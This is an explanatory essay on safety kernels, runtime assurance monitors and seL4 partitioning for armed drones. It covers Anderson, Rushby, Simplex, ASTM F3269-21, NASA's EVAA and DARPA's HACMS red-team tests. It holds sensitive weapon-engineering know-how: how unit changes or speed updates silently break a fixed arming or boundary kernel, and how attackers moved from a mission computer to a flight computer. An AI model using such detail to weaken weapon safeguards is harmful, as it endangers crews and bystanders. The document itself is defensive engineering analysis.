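# Keeping a fixed safety kernel separate from frequently updated guidance and perception software in drones

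## What a safety kernel is and what it can guarantee

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons, or that is itself the weapon and flies into its target with a warhead on board. Software does much of the steering. In a war between capable opponents, that software changes often, sometimes within weeks, because the other side changes its jamming, decoys and vehicles. Each update can introduce new errors. One proposed safeguard is a safety kernel, a small fixed component that every dangerous action must pass through and that can block the action. The kernel enforces a few limits (when the warhead may arm, where the drone may fly, when the flight must end), and software updates do not change it. The enforced separation between the kernel and the software that changes is called the partition.

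The idea behind safety kernels began in the early 1970s with military computers that held secrets, and moved into safety engineering over the next two decades through work on reactors, surgical devices, traffic lights and airliners. The main result of that work also applies to drones, because it concerns what any small checking component can guarantee about large software that nobody fully trusts.

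### The parts of an armed drone

Many small armed drones have two computers. The flight controller stabilises the drone and drives its motors. The companion computer is more powerful and runs the guidance and perception software, which interprets sensor data, tracks targets and chooses where to fly. The companion computer sends commands, such as a direction and a speed, to the flight controller, which turns them into motor speeds. Simpler drones have no companion computer, and a pilot on the ground steers them by video.

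Both computers receive data from cameras, a satellite navigation receiver and motion sensors. A radio link carries video to the operator and orders back to the drone. The warhead has an arming controller, which keeps it safe until set conditions are met.

These parts go out of date at very different rates. Perception software needs updating when the enemy builds better decoys or covers its vehicles with netting, and radio settings need updating when a jammer moves to a new frequency. The flight controller depends mostly on the airframe and motors, so it needs new software less often, though makers do update it. The conditions for arming hardly depend on the enemy. The one that matters most to the launch crew is how far the warhead must travel before it stops endangering them, and this distance rarely needs to change because it depends on the warhead's size and the reach of its fragments.

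### From secrets to safety

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports a panel's findings for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Any of those people might write a program to steal information they were not allowed to see. The panel proposed a single mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program. The software part of that mechanism is the security kernel.

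The panel set three requirements for the kernel: no program may bypass it, no program it checks may alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without that analysis and testing, nobody can know that the first two requirements are met. Because no program may bypass the kernel, any program that designers exempt from the kernel's check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements.

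Anderson showed how a Honeywell system of the time failed. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system was itself unsuitable as a kernel because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

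In the 1980s the computer scientist John Rushby asked whether the same structure could guarantee safety as well as secrecy. *Kernels for Safety?* (Rushby, 1989) concludes that a kernel can guarantee that certain faults of commission will not occur. A fault of commission is doing something that must not be done, such as arming a weapon over one's own troops. A kernel does not give the same guarantee against faults of omission, which are failures to do something that must be done, such as ending a flight that has gone astray.

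A kernel influences the software above it only through what it does not provide, as Rushby explained in *Critical System Properties* (1993). If the kernel offers no way to perform an action, and no other way exists, no program above it can perform that action, even a badly written one. A kernel can also enforce the order of steps by withholding the means to perform them. In Rushby's example, "ready, aim, fire", a kernel can ensure that firing never comes before aiming, but not that the aim is good.

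Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, a report from George Mason University, restated the argument as two conditions. The kernel must control the variables that appear in the safety rule. And nothing that happens outside the kernel may be able to make the rule false. In symbols, the kernel's designer has to show

∀α ∈ op\* : P(α)

where P is the safety rule, op stands for any operation inside or outside the kernel, and α is any sequence of such operations, in any order and of any length.

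This guarantee is attractive for software that changes every few weeks because the proof covers every possible behaviour of the software outside the kernel, including that of versions nobody has written yet. Designers of security kernels even assume that a malicious opponent wrote the rest of the system. A kernel that really meets both conditions therefore needs no new safety argument when the outside software changes.

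Ammann tried this on a traffic light controller, a type of system whose source code can exceed 10 megabytes in practice. The kernel has seven operations and maintains four rules. One rule is that, in normal operation, at least one of two conflicting directions always shows red. An earlier published program for a simple crossing let a light go from green to red with no yellow between. With the kernel in place, a request to make that change fails. Ammann offered sketches of proofs and code rather than a working intersection, so the exercise shows that the method can handle a realistic set of rules but gives little evidence of how it holds up in service.

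### Which limits fit a kernel

The rule that a warhead must never arm within 200 m of its launch point forbids one physical action, and the rest of the drone can perform that action only through the arming controller. If the controller withholds arming, no message from the companion computer can override it. It is also tolerable for the controller to break in a way that never arms the warhead. The attack fails and the dud endangers whoever finds it, but the launch crew is safe.

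The weak spot is the distance, because Ammann's condition about variables applies to it as well as to the arming. Suppose the arming controller receives its distance from the companion computer, and an update switches that figure from metres to feet. The unchanged kernel now permits arming at 200 feet, or about 61 m, instead of 200 m. This is a hidden dependency, an assumption built into the kernel about the updated software, which an update can break without changing the kernel. The guarantee holds only if the distance comes from a measurement that the updated software cannot influence.

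"Hit only lawful targets" is a different kind of rule, because whether a target is lawful depends on whether a vehicle is an ambulance, whether a soldier has surrendered, how many civilians are nearby and what the attack would achieve. A small component has no variables that hold such facts. The only estimate of them on board comes from the perception software, which is the part that changes most. Designers could move perception into the kernel, but the kernel would then contain a large trained network that nobody can check completely and that must change whenever the targets do. Its estimate could also still be wrong. A kernel can enforce a narrower rule, such as no strike without a fresh authorisation from an operator. This guarantees that an operator authorised the strike, but not that the operator judged well.

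The other two limits fall in between. Enforcing a boundary on where the drone may fly requires a trustworthy position, which is hard to get when the enemy jams or fakes satellite signals. Enforcing a rule that the flight must end at some point requires the kernel to act, and failing to act is a fault of omission.

Rushby describes a partial way round this, using an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. A reactor protection program can start with every reading marked as good and flag the bad ones, or start with every reading flagged and clear the good ones. If the second program stalls halfway, the remaining flags shut the reactor down. A drone could likewise need continuous permission to stay in the air. But while a reactor is fairly safe once shut down, a drone that loses permission has to come down, which may not be safe. Rushby names flight control as the clearest case of a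 system with no safe alternative to normal service, and inadvertent release of weapons as a natural case for the approach that focuses on preventing specific events. On that reasoning, the arming limit is the best candidate for a kernel, and the flight limits need something more, such as the Simplex architecture, in which a simple backup controller takes over from a complex one.

### Three ways to separate

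A safety kernel is only as reliable as the partition that separates it from other software. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a study for US aviation and space agencies, Rushby (1999) proposed that a partitioned system should contain faults as well as one in which each function has its own processor, its own devices and dedicated lines for every message. Real designs fall short of this benchmark because their functions share resources, and a fault can spread through any shared resource.

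The benchmark is stricter than a safety kernel needs. Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection* repeats a distinction from aviation certification. A component is strictly protected from another if the other cannot affect its operation at all, and safely protected if the other cannot affect its safety properties. An arming controller needs only safe protection. A bad update can be allowed to stop it from arming, as long as the update cannot make it arm early.

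Designers can separate the kernel from the updated software by running the kernel on its own processor, by running both on one processor under an operating system that isolates them, or by making the kernel a fixed code path inside the shared software. The table lists what the kernel and the updated software usually still share.

| Separation | Power | Sensors | Clock | Data bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
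| Another processor | Usually one battery | Shared, unless the kernel has its own | Separate | Shared wherever the two computers exchange messages |
| Isolating operating system | Shared | Each can belong to one side only | Shared | Shared, with access under the operating system's control |
| Fixed code path | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |

A separate processor comes closest to the benchmark, and airliners traditionally used a separate computer for each function. Rushby notes that each additional computer must be bought and maintained, takes up space, adds weight, and needs power and cooling. On a small drone, the added weight and power use reduce range and payload. The two computers also still share a battery, so a sudden drop in voltage could reset both at once. That would be a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats two protections assumed to be independent.

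The data bus, which carries messages between components, can also break the separation. Rushby describes how the spacecraft Clementine was lost after a software fault put garbage on an unguarded bus and a device on that bus interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. One remedy is a bus guardian, an independent component that prevents each computer from transmitting outside its time slot.

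A safety mechanism outside the updated software also has less information to work with. Traffic lights already have a separate safety device outside the controller, and it catches dangers that no internal kernel can detect, such as a short circuit that turns on two green lights. But it applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds to every crossing. Ammann points out that if the engineer has specified 6 seconds for a crossing, the device will still accept 5, while a kernel inside the controller has the local figures and will reject it. Ammann wanted both the external device and an internal kernel.

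An isolating operating system makes one processor behave like several. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) calls the core of such a system a separation kernel. seL4 is a well-known modern example. The paper describes an earlier one, built by a British military laboratory, that took up only about 5,000 words of memory, including its stack and data. To keep it that small, its designers gave every program a fixed area of memory and its own devices, and banned devices that write to memory directly, because those evade the hardware's memory protection.

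That system also let each program keep the processor until it released it. This is harmless if a rule only forbids actions, because a kernel that never runs never permits anything. But it could be fatal if a rule must end a flight, since one stuck program would prevent the kernel from running. The usual defence is a timer that forcibly interrupts the running program, but even that can fail if it is badly designed. Rushby reports that the spacecraft Magellan got stuck in a loop that did nothing except reset the timer meant to catch stuck programs.

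A fixed code path requires the fewest resources of the options. It is a single routine in the shared software that every dangerous command must pass through. Ammann's traffic-light kernel works this way. Its proofs assume that the rest of the program cannot write to the kernel's variables, so the system must enforce that separation. The Phobos I spacecraft had no such protection, and the mission was lost when keyboard input overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

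Software fault isolation can supply the missing barrier by adding checks to a program's machine code wherever the program might reach outside its own memory. Rushby cites a slowdown of only 4 per cent. But someone has to analyse every program this way, while hardware memory protection needs its main analysis only once. If new guidance software arrived every few weeks, the analysis would have to be repeated each time. An update that replaces everything on the computer would also replace the fixed code path.

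### Four questions for any design

1. What physical action does the kernel control? Knight and Wika, in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, describe a kernel that controls access to all of a system's devices whatever the application software does. They contrast it with designs, also called safety kernels, that offer protective services which work only if the application uses them properly. One of their cases was an experimental machine that steers a small magnet through a patient's brain. Its rules concern things that a kernel can hold back, such as any coil current outside the range from -100 to +100 amperes. If a drone's kernel can only send a warning to the flight controller, the answer to this question is "none".

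2. What data does it take from the updated side? Knight and Wika also required the coil currents to go to zero whenever the vision system lost sight of the magnet. That rule is only as good as the vision system's report that it still has the magnet in view. Every such input is a possible hidden dependency, and each one needs either an independent measurement or a new test after an update. The companion paper, Wika and Knight (1994), in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, assumes that the application and system software around the kernel is unreliable or of unknown quality, which is a sensible starting point for guidance software written in a hurry.

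3. Who can change or disable it? In 1972 Anderson already saw maintenance as a way in. Where the manufacturer maintains and improves the software, the panel warned, nobody can certify that it contains no hidden trap door. A drone that receives frequent updates has such a route by design. If the same people can use the same connection to rewrite the kernel, then its fixed limits are fixed only by their restraint.

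4. What performance does it cost? This is where kernels have tended to erode. Ideally a security kernel contains only what its three demands require, but Rushby observed that designers usually had to move other functions inside to get acceptable speed, and had to let some "trusted processes" outside the kernel break its rules. Some of this is avoidable by choosing the rules well. Ammann left the minimum length of a green light out of the traffic kernel, because a short green is not dangerous and an ambulance may need one. Knight and Wika sorted the rules of their two test systems, 85 in all, into twelve categories and planned a prototype for the six closest to the devices, partly because enforcing the rest would have hurt cost and performance. A badly chosen rule does more damage. Rushby describes a message filter between a secret and a less secret computer, built on a kernel that allowed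 information to flow only towards the secret side. The filter also had to send approved messages the other way, so its builders added trusted processes whose whole purpose was to get round the kernel, and verifying those processes took far more resources than the project had planned.

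## Runtime monitors that take over from the guidance software

A drone flying towards a boundary at 20 m/s will cross it unless something brakes or turns the drone, so blocking commands is not enough. The Simplex architecture adds a backup controller that can brake or turn it. A high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe does the normal flying. On an armed drone, this is the guidance and perception software. The backup controller is simple enough to test thoroughly and can do little more than stop and hover or fly in a circle. A runtime monitor checks many times a second whether the backup controller could still keep the drone within its limits, and hands control to it just before that stops being possible.

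### An architecture for safe upgrades

Simplex began as a way to change software safely. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because a bad update could halt operations. In one of their examples, a research department showed on a pilot plant that a minor software change would improve a factory's yield. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to that code had shut the process down.

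When several computers vote on each command, engineers who update only a minority of them will see the improvement outvoted, but if they update the majority, a bug can bring the system down. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox. They proposed checking the state of the machine instead of comparing the computers' commands. Two controllers may then give different commands, as long as both keep the machine within the same limits. They compared this to an airliner's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks, which work differently but both keep the passengers alive.

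When a Simplex system includes a safety unit, all commands from the new controller go through that unit, as they would through a safety kernel. A new version first receives live data while the system monitors its output without using it, and it takes control only once that output has settled. To demonstrate this, Sha and colleagues had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it, and invited audiences to edit the control program while it ran. People could insert any bug into the application software, and the researchers reported that control never got worse. However, a pendulum is an easy case because its physics are simple and no enemy is trying to fool its sensors.

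Sha and colleagues also expected the checks to slow a system down, and wanted engineers to be able to relax them as a new component proved reliable. Guidance software that changes every few weeks is hardly in use long enough to be proven reliable, so a drone would have to run the full checks and accept the slowdown indefinitely.

### When the monitor switches

The monitor's decision depends on two sets of states, where a state is the drone's position and velocity at one moment. The safe set contains every state that breaks no limit at that moment. The recoverable set is smaller and contains only the states from which the backup controller, if it took over at once, could keep the drone in the safe set from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) instead calls the larger set the constraint set and the smaller one the safe set.

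Their example of the difference is a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. If a vehicle heads straight for a boundary at speed v, at distance d, and can brake at a rate a, its state is recoverable, ignoring any delay, when

v² / (2a) ≤ d

The switching rule follows from this. Let x be the current state, g the command from the guidance software, b the command from the backup controller and R the recoverable set. Let f(x, g) be the state that the monitor predicts for its next check if the drone obeys g. In the form that *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives it, the rule is

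send g if f(x, g) ∈ R; otherwise send b

Suppose the drone starts in R. If the monitor sends g, the drone will still be in R at the next check, because the monitor has just tested for that. If it sends b, the drone also stays in R, because R contains only states that the backup controller can handle. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the drone stays in R for the whole flight. This holds however the guidance software chose g, so Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that software. But the argument relies on f and R, which come from a model of the vehicle, and the researchers warn that the guarantee is invalid if the real vehicle differs significantly from the model.

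Engineers can compute R, the set of states the monitor treats as recoverable, before the flight. This makes the check fast, but R usually leaves out many recoverable states. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during the flight, which copes better with changing surroundings but becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common way to allow for the time between checks is to shrink R by the most the state can change in one time step, and to switch to the backup as soon as the drone leaves the smaller set.

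The shape of R also depends on the backup controller. A multirotor drone can stop in the air, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving, so its backup controller may fly a circle, and R must leave room for the turn. A separate device that cuts power to the motors needs no backup controller, but the drone then falls. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup controller in advance, so the monitor has more to check in flight.

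The more a monitor checks, the longer it takes, and a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno found in an experiment with a small indoor drone that the monitor itself could be too slow. A person with a game controller stood in for unpredictable software, and six cameras tracked the drone's position. The monitor used a general-purpose theorem prover to decide whether each command would keep the drone inside a virtual fence, but the team could not establish the prover's worst-case running time. The team also wrote code that orders the drone to hover if no command has arrived just before a deadline. They designed it for bugs that delay the unverified software, but it also made the drone hover when the prover took too long, which kept the drone inside the fence.

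Designers also have to decide whether the guidance software ever gets control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), which presents a variant of Simplex for learned controllers, points out that in traditional Simplex it does not. On a strike drone, every false alarm would then cause the mission to fail. Returning control as soon as the drone is back in R avoids this, but control may switch repeatedly between the two controllers near the edge of R.

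### The parts named in ASTM F3269-21

The standards body ASTM International turned this design into requirements for aircraft, mainly uncrewed ones. The current edition, ASTM F3269-21, dates from 2021, and its title begins *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The table lists the five parts of the design named in the standard, with an example of how a guidance update could disrupt each one on a drone.

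| Part | What it does | How a guidance update could upset it |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the aircraft in normal operation, without the usual aviation evidence that its design is sound | The update replaces it |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the monitor and the recovery functions use it | A plausible value in a new unit could pass the checks |
| Safety monitor | Compares behaviour with a threshold and chooses which part has control | The threshold may assume the old top speed |
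| Switch | Passes on the output of exactly one source | A new command route could bypass it |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft within its limits | It may have to start from a speed that nobody tested |

The monitor's threshold lies inside the hard limit. When the aircraft crosses the threshold, a recovery function takes over, and if the aircraft then crosses the hard limit as well, the system has failed. The standard also requires designers to work out where this protection applies. If Rᵢ is the set of conditions in which recovery function i works, and Mⱼ the set in which monitor j detects trouble, the coverage is

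(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Designers must ensure that the drone operates only in conditions its safety kernel covers. A software update that makes the drone fly faster or lower can take it outside those conditions, even if the kernel is unchanged.

One aim of the 2021 edition, ASTM F3269-21, is to let makers upgrade the complex function after certification with as little change to the approval as possible, but it weakened the requirement for a partition. Under the 2017 edition, the manufacturer "shall partition the complex function" from the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions. The 2021 edition replaced this with a recommendation that designers "should leverage the concepts of partitioning and modularity". The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for best practices. Designers must still build the protective parts to the level of assurance that a safety assessment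 requires, which may lead them to use a partition anyway. However, a claim to comply with the 2021 edition does not by itself show that a drone has one.

The standard also describes how a monitor can reduce performance. According to its appendix on avoiding collisions with the ground, a pilot will regard a monitor with too cautious a threshold as a nuisance that interferes with the mission. If the threshold is not cautious enough, errors in the system can carry the aircraft past the limit.

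### NASA's EVAA and its flight history

That appendix describes a type of system with a long record in piloted aircraft. The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to F-16 fighters in 2014. It predicts the aircraft's escape path, compares it with a map of the terrain and takes over at the last moment. In this system, the pilot is the unverified controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe how, in May 2016, a student lost consciousness during a turn at almost 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to NASA, which helped to develop the system, it had saved 11 F-16 pilots by the time the agency described its successor.

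That successor, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), deals with several dangers at once. Each danger has its own monitor and recovery manoeuvre. The manoeuvres can conflict, for example when a drone must turn to avoid a hill but the turn would take it into a no-fly zone. A component that NASA calls the Moral Compass decides which monitor gets control. *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, a set of slides by the project's leader, Skoog, describes this choice as depending on what is at stake. A collision in the air counts as a loss of life, and a collision with the ground as a loss of property. An armed drone would need a different ranking, since a crash with a warhead on board can also kill people.

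EVAA has been flight-tested much less than the F-16 system. Skoog reports that flight tests began in May 2017. The aircraft followed waypoints while a no-fly zone on one side and a 600-foot obstacle in its path put the boundary monitor and the ground collision monitor in conflict. The second phase was to use the HQ-90, a 103-pound drone that takes off vertically and cruises on wings. But the pandemic kept the team from completing flight tests, so the later results come from simulators, as *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) also records. NASA says EVAA avoided mid-air collisions in these simulations far more reliably than proposed standards for small drones would require.

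*Supervised Autonomous Function Executive*, a presentation by the contractor MTSI on its own version of the software, says that EVAA has flown on several aircraft since 2010. MTSI worked alongside the NASA team, but according to Skoog's timeline, the team finished EVAA's code in March 2017, so MTSI is probably counting flights of the earlier collision avoidance systems. Those flights provide good evidence for individual monitors but little evidence about how EVAA chooses between them.

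### Resilient Shield for Hivemind

Skoog later led Level 5 Autonomy Labs, which works with the US defence company Shield AI on a similar set of monitors called Resilient Shield. The monitors sit between the flight control software and Hivemind, Shield AI's mission software, which also flies on the US Air Force's YFQ-44A drone wingman. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), a company account from December, describes three sets of flights that year.

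In June, a Cessna 170 light aircraft carried the ground collision monitor on a small processor. The monitor issued "Pull Up" alerts when it detected simulated terrain ahead, but Logan does not report that it took control. In August, the team first flew the monitor with Hivemind, on a remote-controlled aircraft, the Believer. Hivemind planned a route into simulated terrain, and the monitor intervened to prevent the impact. In November, on a Bearhawk 5 aircraft, the team added a monitor that keeps the aircraft a minimum distance from other traffic. They flew four types of encounter and one case where terrain on one side and traffic on the other forced the aircraft to turn left and climb.

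These flights show that the monitor can override Hivemind on a small aircraft and that two monitors can work together. Logan does not give the number of runs, missed dangers or false alarms, so we cannot tell how often the monitor works. In the November flights, the monitor located other aircraft from the positions they broadcast by radio, but enemy aircraft are unlikely to broadcast theirs. Hivemind and the flight controller ran on separate computers in August, but Logan does not say which computer ran the monitor, so the strength of the partition is unclear.

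In December 2025, Shield AI also planned to add emergency avoidance of aircraft that do not cooperate, and later to connect the system to the collision avoidance equipment that airliners use. It wanted the monitors to work on everything from small drones to large combat aircraft, and to include them in its Hivemind development kit by mid-2026. Shield AI published no headline about that release between 16 July and 1 September 2026. This is weak evidence of a delay, since the company could have released the monitors earlier or without a headline.

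Interest in such monitors comes partly from how quickly the software they monitor changes. Johns Hopkins APL's *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime* describes a watchdog for a US Air Force programme meant to test and revise autonomy software rapidly. But neither Skoog nor Logan reports testing whether the same monitor can be kept through a series of updates, which is a different test from whether it catches a bad command in flight.

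### How an update can break an unchanged monitor

Suppose a drone flies straight towards a boundary at speed v. The monitor needs a time t to react, and the backup controller then brakes at a rate a. The distance at which it must switch is

d = vt + v² / (2a)

A drone that flies at 20 m/s, takes 0.2 s to react and brakes at 4 m/s² travels 4 m before braking starts and 50 m while braking. The designers store the total stopping distance, 54 m, in the kernel, test it and leave it unchanged. If an update to the guidance software later raises the speed to 30 m/s, the drone needs 118.5 m to stop, but the kernel still uses 54 m.

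| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 4 m | 50 m | 54 m |
| 30 m/s | 6 m | 112.5 m | 118.5 m |

The drone's speed has risen by half, which more than doubles the switching distance it needs, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The kernel still switches at 54 m, so the drone crosses the boundary at almost 23 m/s, faster than its top speed before the update, and stops 64.5 m beyond it. The kernel would still pass its original tests because its code has not changed.

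Engineers need not repeat the verification after an update if the recoverable set covers every speed the drone can reach, but a fixed distance of 54 m describes that set at only one speed.

Mathematical proof does not remove such assumptions, though it does make them visible. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover to check Simplex designs for drones while treating the main controller as a black box. In one case, two drones fly towards each other and the backup controller moves one of them sideways. It must have control before the gap shrinks to

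D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

where D is the required separation, V the maximum speed of each drone, τ the longest time between checks and A the sideways acceleration. With a separation of 10 m, checks every 0.2 s and an acceleration of 4 m/s², the gap is about 107 m at 20 m/s and 156 m at 30 m/s. So the black box has one known property, its maximum speed. If an update raises that speed, the theorem is still true but no longer describes the drone.

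Assumptions about braking and reaction time can fail, as can those about speed. In the boundary example at 20 m/s, a heavier payload that reduced braking from 4 to 3 m/s² would lengthen the switching distance from 54 m to about 71 m. If new perception software used so much of a shared processor that the monitor's reaction time rose from 0.2 to 0.5 s, the distance would be 60 m. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations, Brat and Pai (2023) advise developers to identify and manage every dependency between a monitor and the system it watches, and to verify that the conditions assumed in the design match those in actual use. This check would catch the change in speed if someone repeated it after each update.

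### What the remedies cost

The kernel can use the drone's measured speed to calculate the distance at which it takes over. This reduces performance only slightly, because the drone may still fly at 30 m/s but has to brake earlier. However, the kernel now needs a speed measurement that the guidance software cannot influence, and even small errors matter. If the drone is flying at 30 m/s and the kernel measures 28 m/s, it switches at 103.6 m and the drone overshoots by about 15 m. Satellite navigation can supply the speed until an enemy jams or fakes the signal. Cameras can also supply it, but if the perception software interprets their images, the kernel again depends on frequently updated software. ASTM F3269-21 allows thresholds that change in flight, but warns that they can be imprecise and may need an extra margin.

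Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) show in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the calculation can be fast. A cautious recoverable set makes the monitor switch too early, so they certified separate recoverable regions for different conditions before operation. During operation, the monitor combined the regions that fitted the current situation. In tests that included a physical wheeled robot under a learned controller, each decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control commands. However, a drone's kernel would have to allow for the worst case every time, and that was almost 150 times the average. The method also works only if the monitor has correct information about the current conditions.

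A speed cap in the kernel keeps the 54 m figure valid but gives up the performance that the update was meant to add. At 20 m/s a drone takes 500 seconds to fly 10 km, compared with 333 seconds at 30 m/s, so the enemy has almost three more minutes to shoot it down. The cap may not avoid the measurement problem either. If the kernel limits only the drone's speed through the air, a tailwind of 10 m/s can still carry it over the ground at 30 m/s. If it limits only the commanded speed, it relies on the flight controller to hold the drone to that speed, so the flight controller must be trusted too.

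Designers could instead store the distance for the airframe's top speed, which would be 208 m if that speed is 40 m/s. The kernel would then need no speed measurement, and no software update could make the drone exceed the assumed speed, although new motors could. But the larger margin leaves less room for normal flight. In a square zone 1 km across, a 54 m margin on every side leaves 80 per cent of the area, while a 208 m margin leaves 34 per cent. The drone could not reach a target in the outer strip, even if it approached slowly.

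A kernel could combine these approaches by calculating the distance when it has a speed it can trust and using 208 m when it does not. The drone would then lose most of its working area whenever jamming left the kernel without a trusted speed. Its operators would also have the strongest reason to want the limit switched off at those times.

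## Isolation inside one computer in DARPA's attack tests

A runtime monitor is useless if the guidance software can overwrite or bypass it. Between 2012 and 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA tested whether a partition could prevent this on real aircraft. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) rebuilt the software of a quadcopter and a helicopter, and DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers to attack them. This is a harsher test than a faulty update, because attackers deliberately look for the worst thing a program can do, which a bug would cause only by accident.

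### Two computers that did not protect each other

The quadcopter was a modified commercial model. The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which is 32 feet long and can fly with or without a pilot. Each had a flight computer, which served as the flight controller, and a mission computer, which is HACMS's name for the companion computer. The mission computer handled the camera and the link to the ground station.

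This separation did not stop the red team. In February 2013, the team took control of every research vehicle that still ran standard software, according to *SMACCM*, a project history by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind the seL4 operating system kernel. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that the team could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere. Breaking into the helicopter took less than an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues.

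DARPA's *HACMS* explains that the red team entered the helicopter's mission computer first and easily reached the flight computer from there. A separate processor gives little protection if it executes any command the other one sends. The mission software was also a single program of 87,000 lines running on Linux, so a weakness in any part exposed the rest.

### How seL4 confined the camera software

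The HACMS engineers kept both computers and divided up the mission computer. They put seL4 underneath its software. seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code, an operating system core that provides only basic services such as memory protection and message passing. A program running on seL4 can use a piece of memory, a device or a message channel only if it holds a capability for it, a token that names the object and the permitted uses. The kernel stores these tokens in its own memory, so programs cannot forge them.

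Klein and colleagues describe the helicopter's conversion in simplified steps. Boeing's engineers first moved the whole mission program and Linux into one virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. This added no security, because all the parts could still reach each other. They then split the program between several virtual machines connected by narrow channels. Finally, they rewrote the communication, encryption and mission management parts as small programs that run directly on seL4. The camera and Wi-Fi software stayed on Linux in its own virtual machine, although the team expected it to contain vulnerabilities.

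The quadcopter had a similar layout. Every message to its flight computer had to pass through one trusted component, which forwarded only commands that the ground station had authenticated. The camera software could send pictures to the ground through that component but had no direct channel to the flight computer. It therefore could not affect the flight, as long as seL4 enforced the layout and the trusted component worked correctly.

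### What the proofs establish

In 2011, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, proved two properties of the kernel's code. Both refer to a policy P, which lists what each component may do to the others. An entry (a, r, b) means that component a holds right r over b, such as the right to write to it or send it messages. Let H(s) be the set of rights that components actually hold when the system is in state s. The first property, authority confinement, is

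if H(s) ⊆ P, then H(s′) ⊆ P

for any state s′ that follows s. So if the policy gives the camera software no right to write to the flight link, it never gains one, whatever it does.

The second property, integrity, requires that if b changes while a is running, P contains an entry that allows a to make that change. For example, if the camera software may only send messages to the mission manager, the only things it can change outside its own partition are the manager's message buffer and the kernel's record of whether the manager is waiting for a message.

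Neither proof depends on the software inside the partition, so new camera software is held to the same limits as the old version without a new proof. The proofs establish, for a working operating system kernel, the kind of guarantee Ammann wanted for traffic lights. But the guarantee does not cover every policy. Engineers must separately check any component that has complete control over another or can grant rights the policy does not provide for.

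The policy can also be wrong. A system of this size has tens of thousands of capabilities and kernel objects, and an error in setting them up could create a security hole. So the HACMS researchers used a tool that generates the settings from the designers' diagram and proves that the two match. The diagram changes if an update needs a new channel, for example because the perception software must now read a second sensor. Someone then has to judge whether the new policy is still safe, even though the kernel has not changed.

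seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The hardware must work correctly and within its operating conditions, so the proofs do not cover a voltage drop on a shared battery. About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. Devices that write to memory directly must also behave, because they could overwrite the kernel. The British kernel that Rushby described in 1981 banned such devices, but modern cameras and network hardware often use direct access for speed. Designers then have to verify the software that drives the device, or add hardware that limits which memory it can reach.

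Integrity also does not ensure that a component gets the processor in time, which matters if that component has to end a flight. To ensure this, engineers need to know the longest time the kernel can take. Researchers calculated such limits for earlier versions of the kernel. The abstracts for seL4's annual summit (seL4, 2026) list work to re-establish them for a 64-bit version.

### The attacks on the rebuilt aircraft

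The red team had all of the new software's design documents, source code and compiled programs. It reported weaknesses after each phase, and the engineers fixed them before the next. The 2021 test in the table took place at the hacker convention DEF CON, where DARPA let anyone try to attack the system, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes.

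| Test | Access given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original aircraft, 2013 | Remote | Control of both aircraft |
| Rebuilt helicopter, over six weeks | Remote, with all code and documents | No way in |
| Rebuilt helicopter, before the flight test | Full control of the camera partition | No effect outside the partition |
| Rebuilt helicopter in flight, February 2017 | The camera software and a maintenance USB stick | Some subsystems compromised, safe flight unaffected |
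| Rebuilt quadcopter, August 2021 | Full control of the camera software | No takeover |

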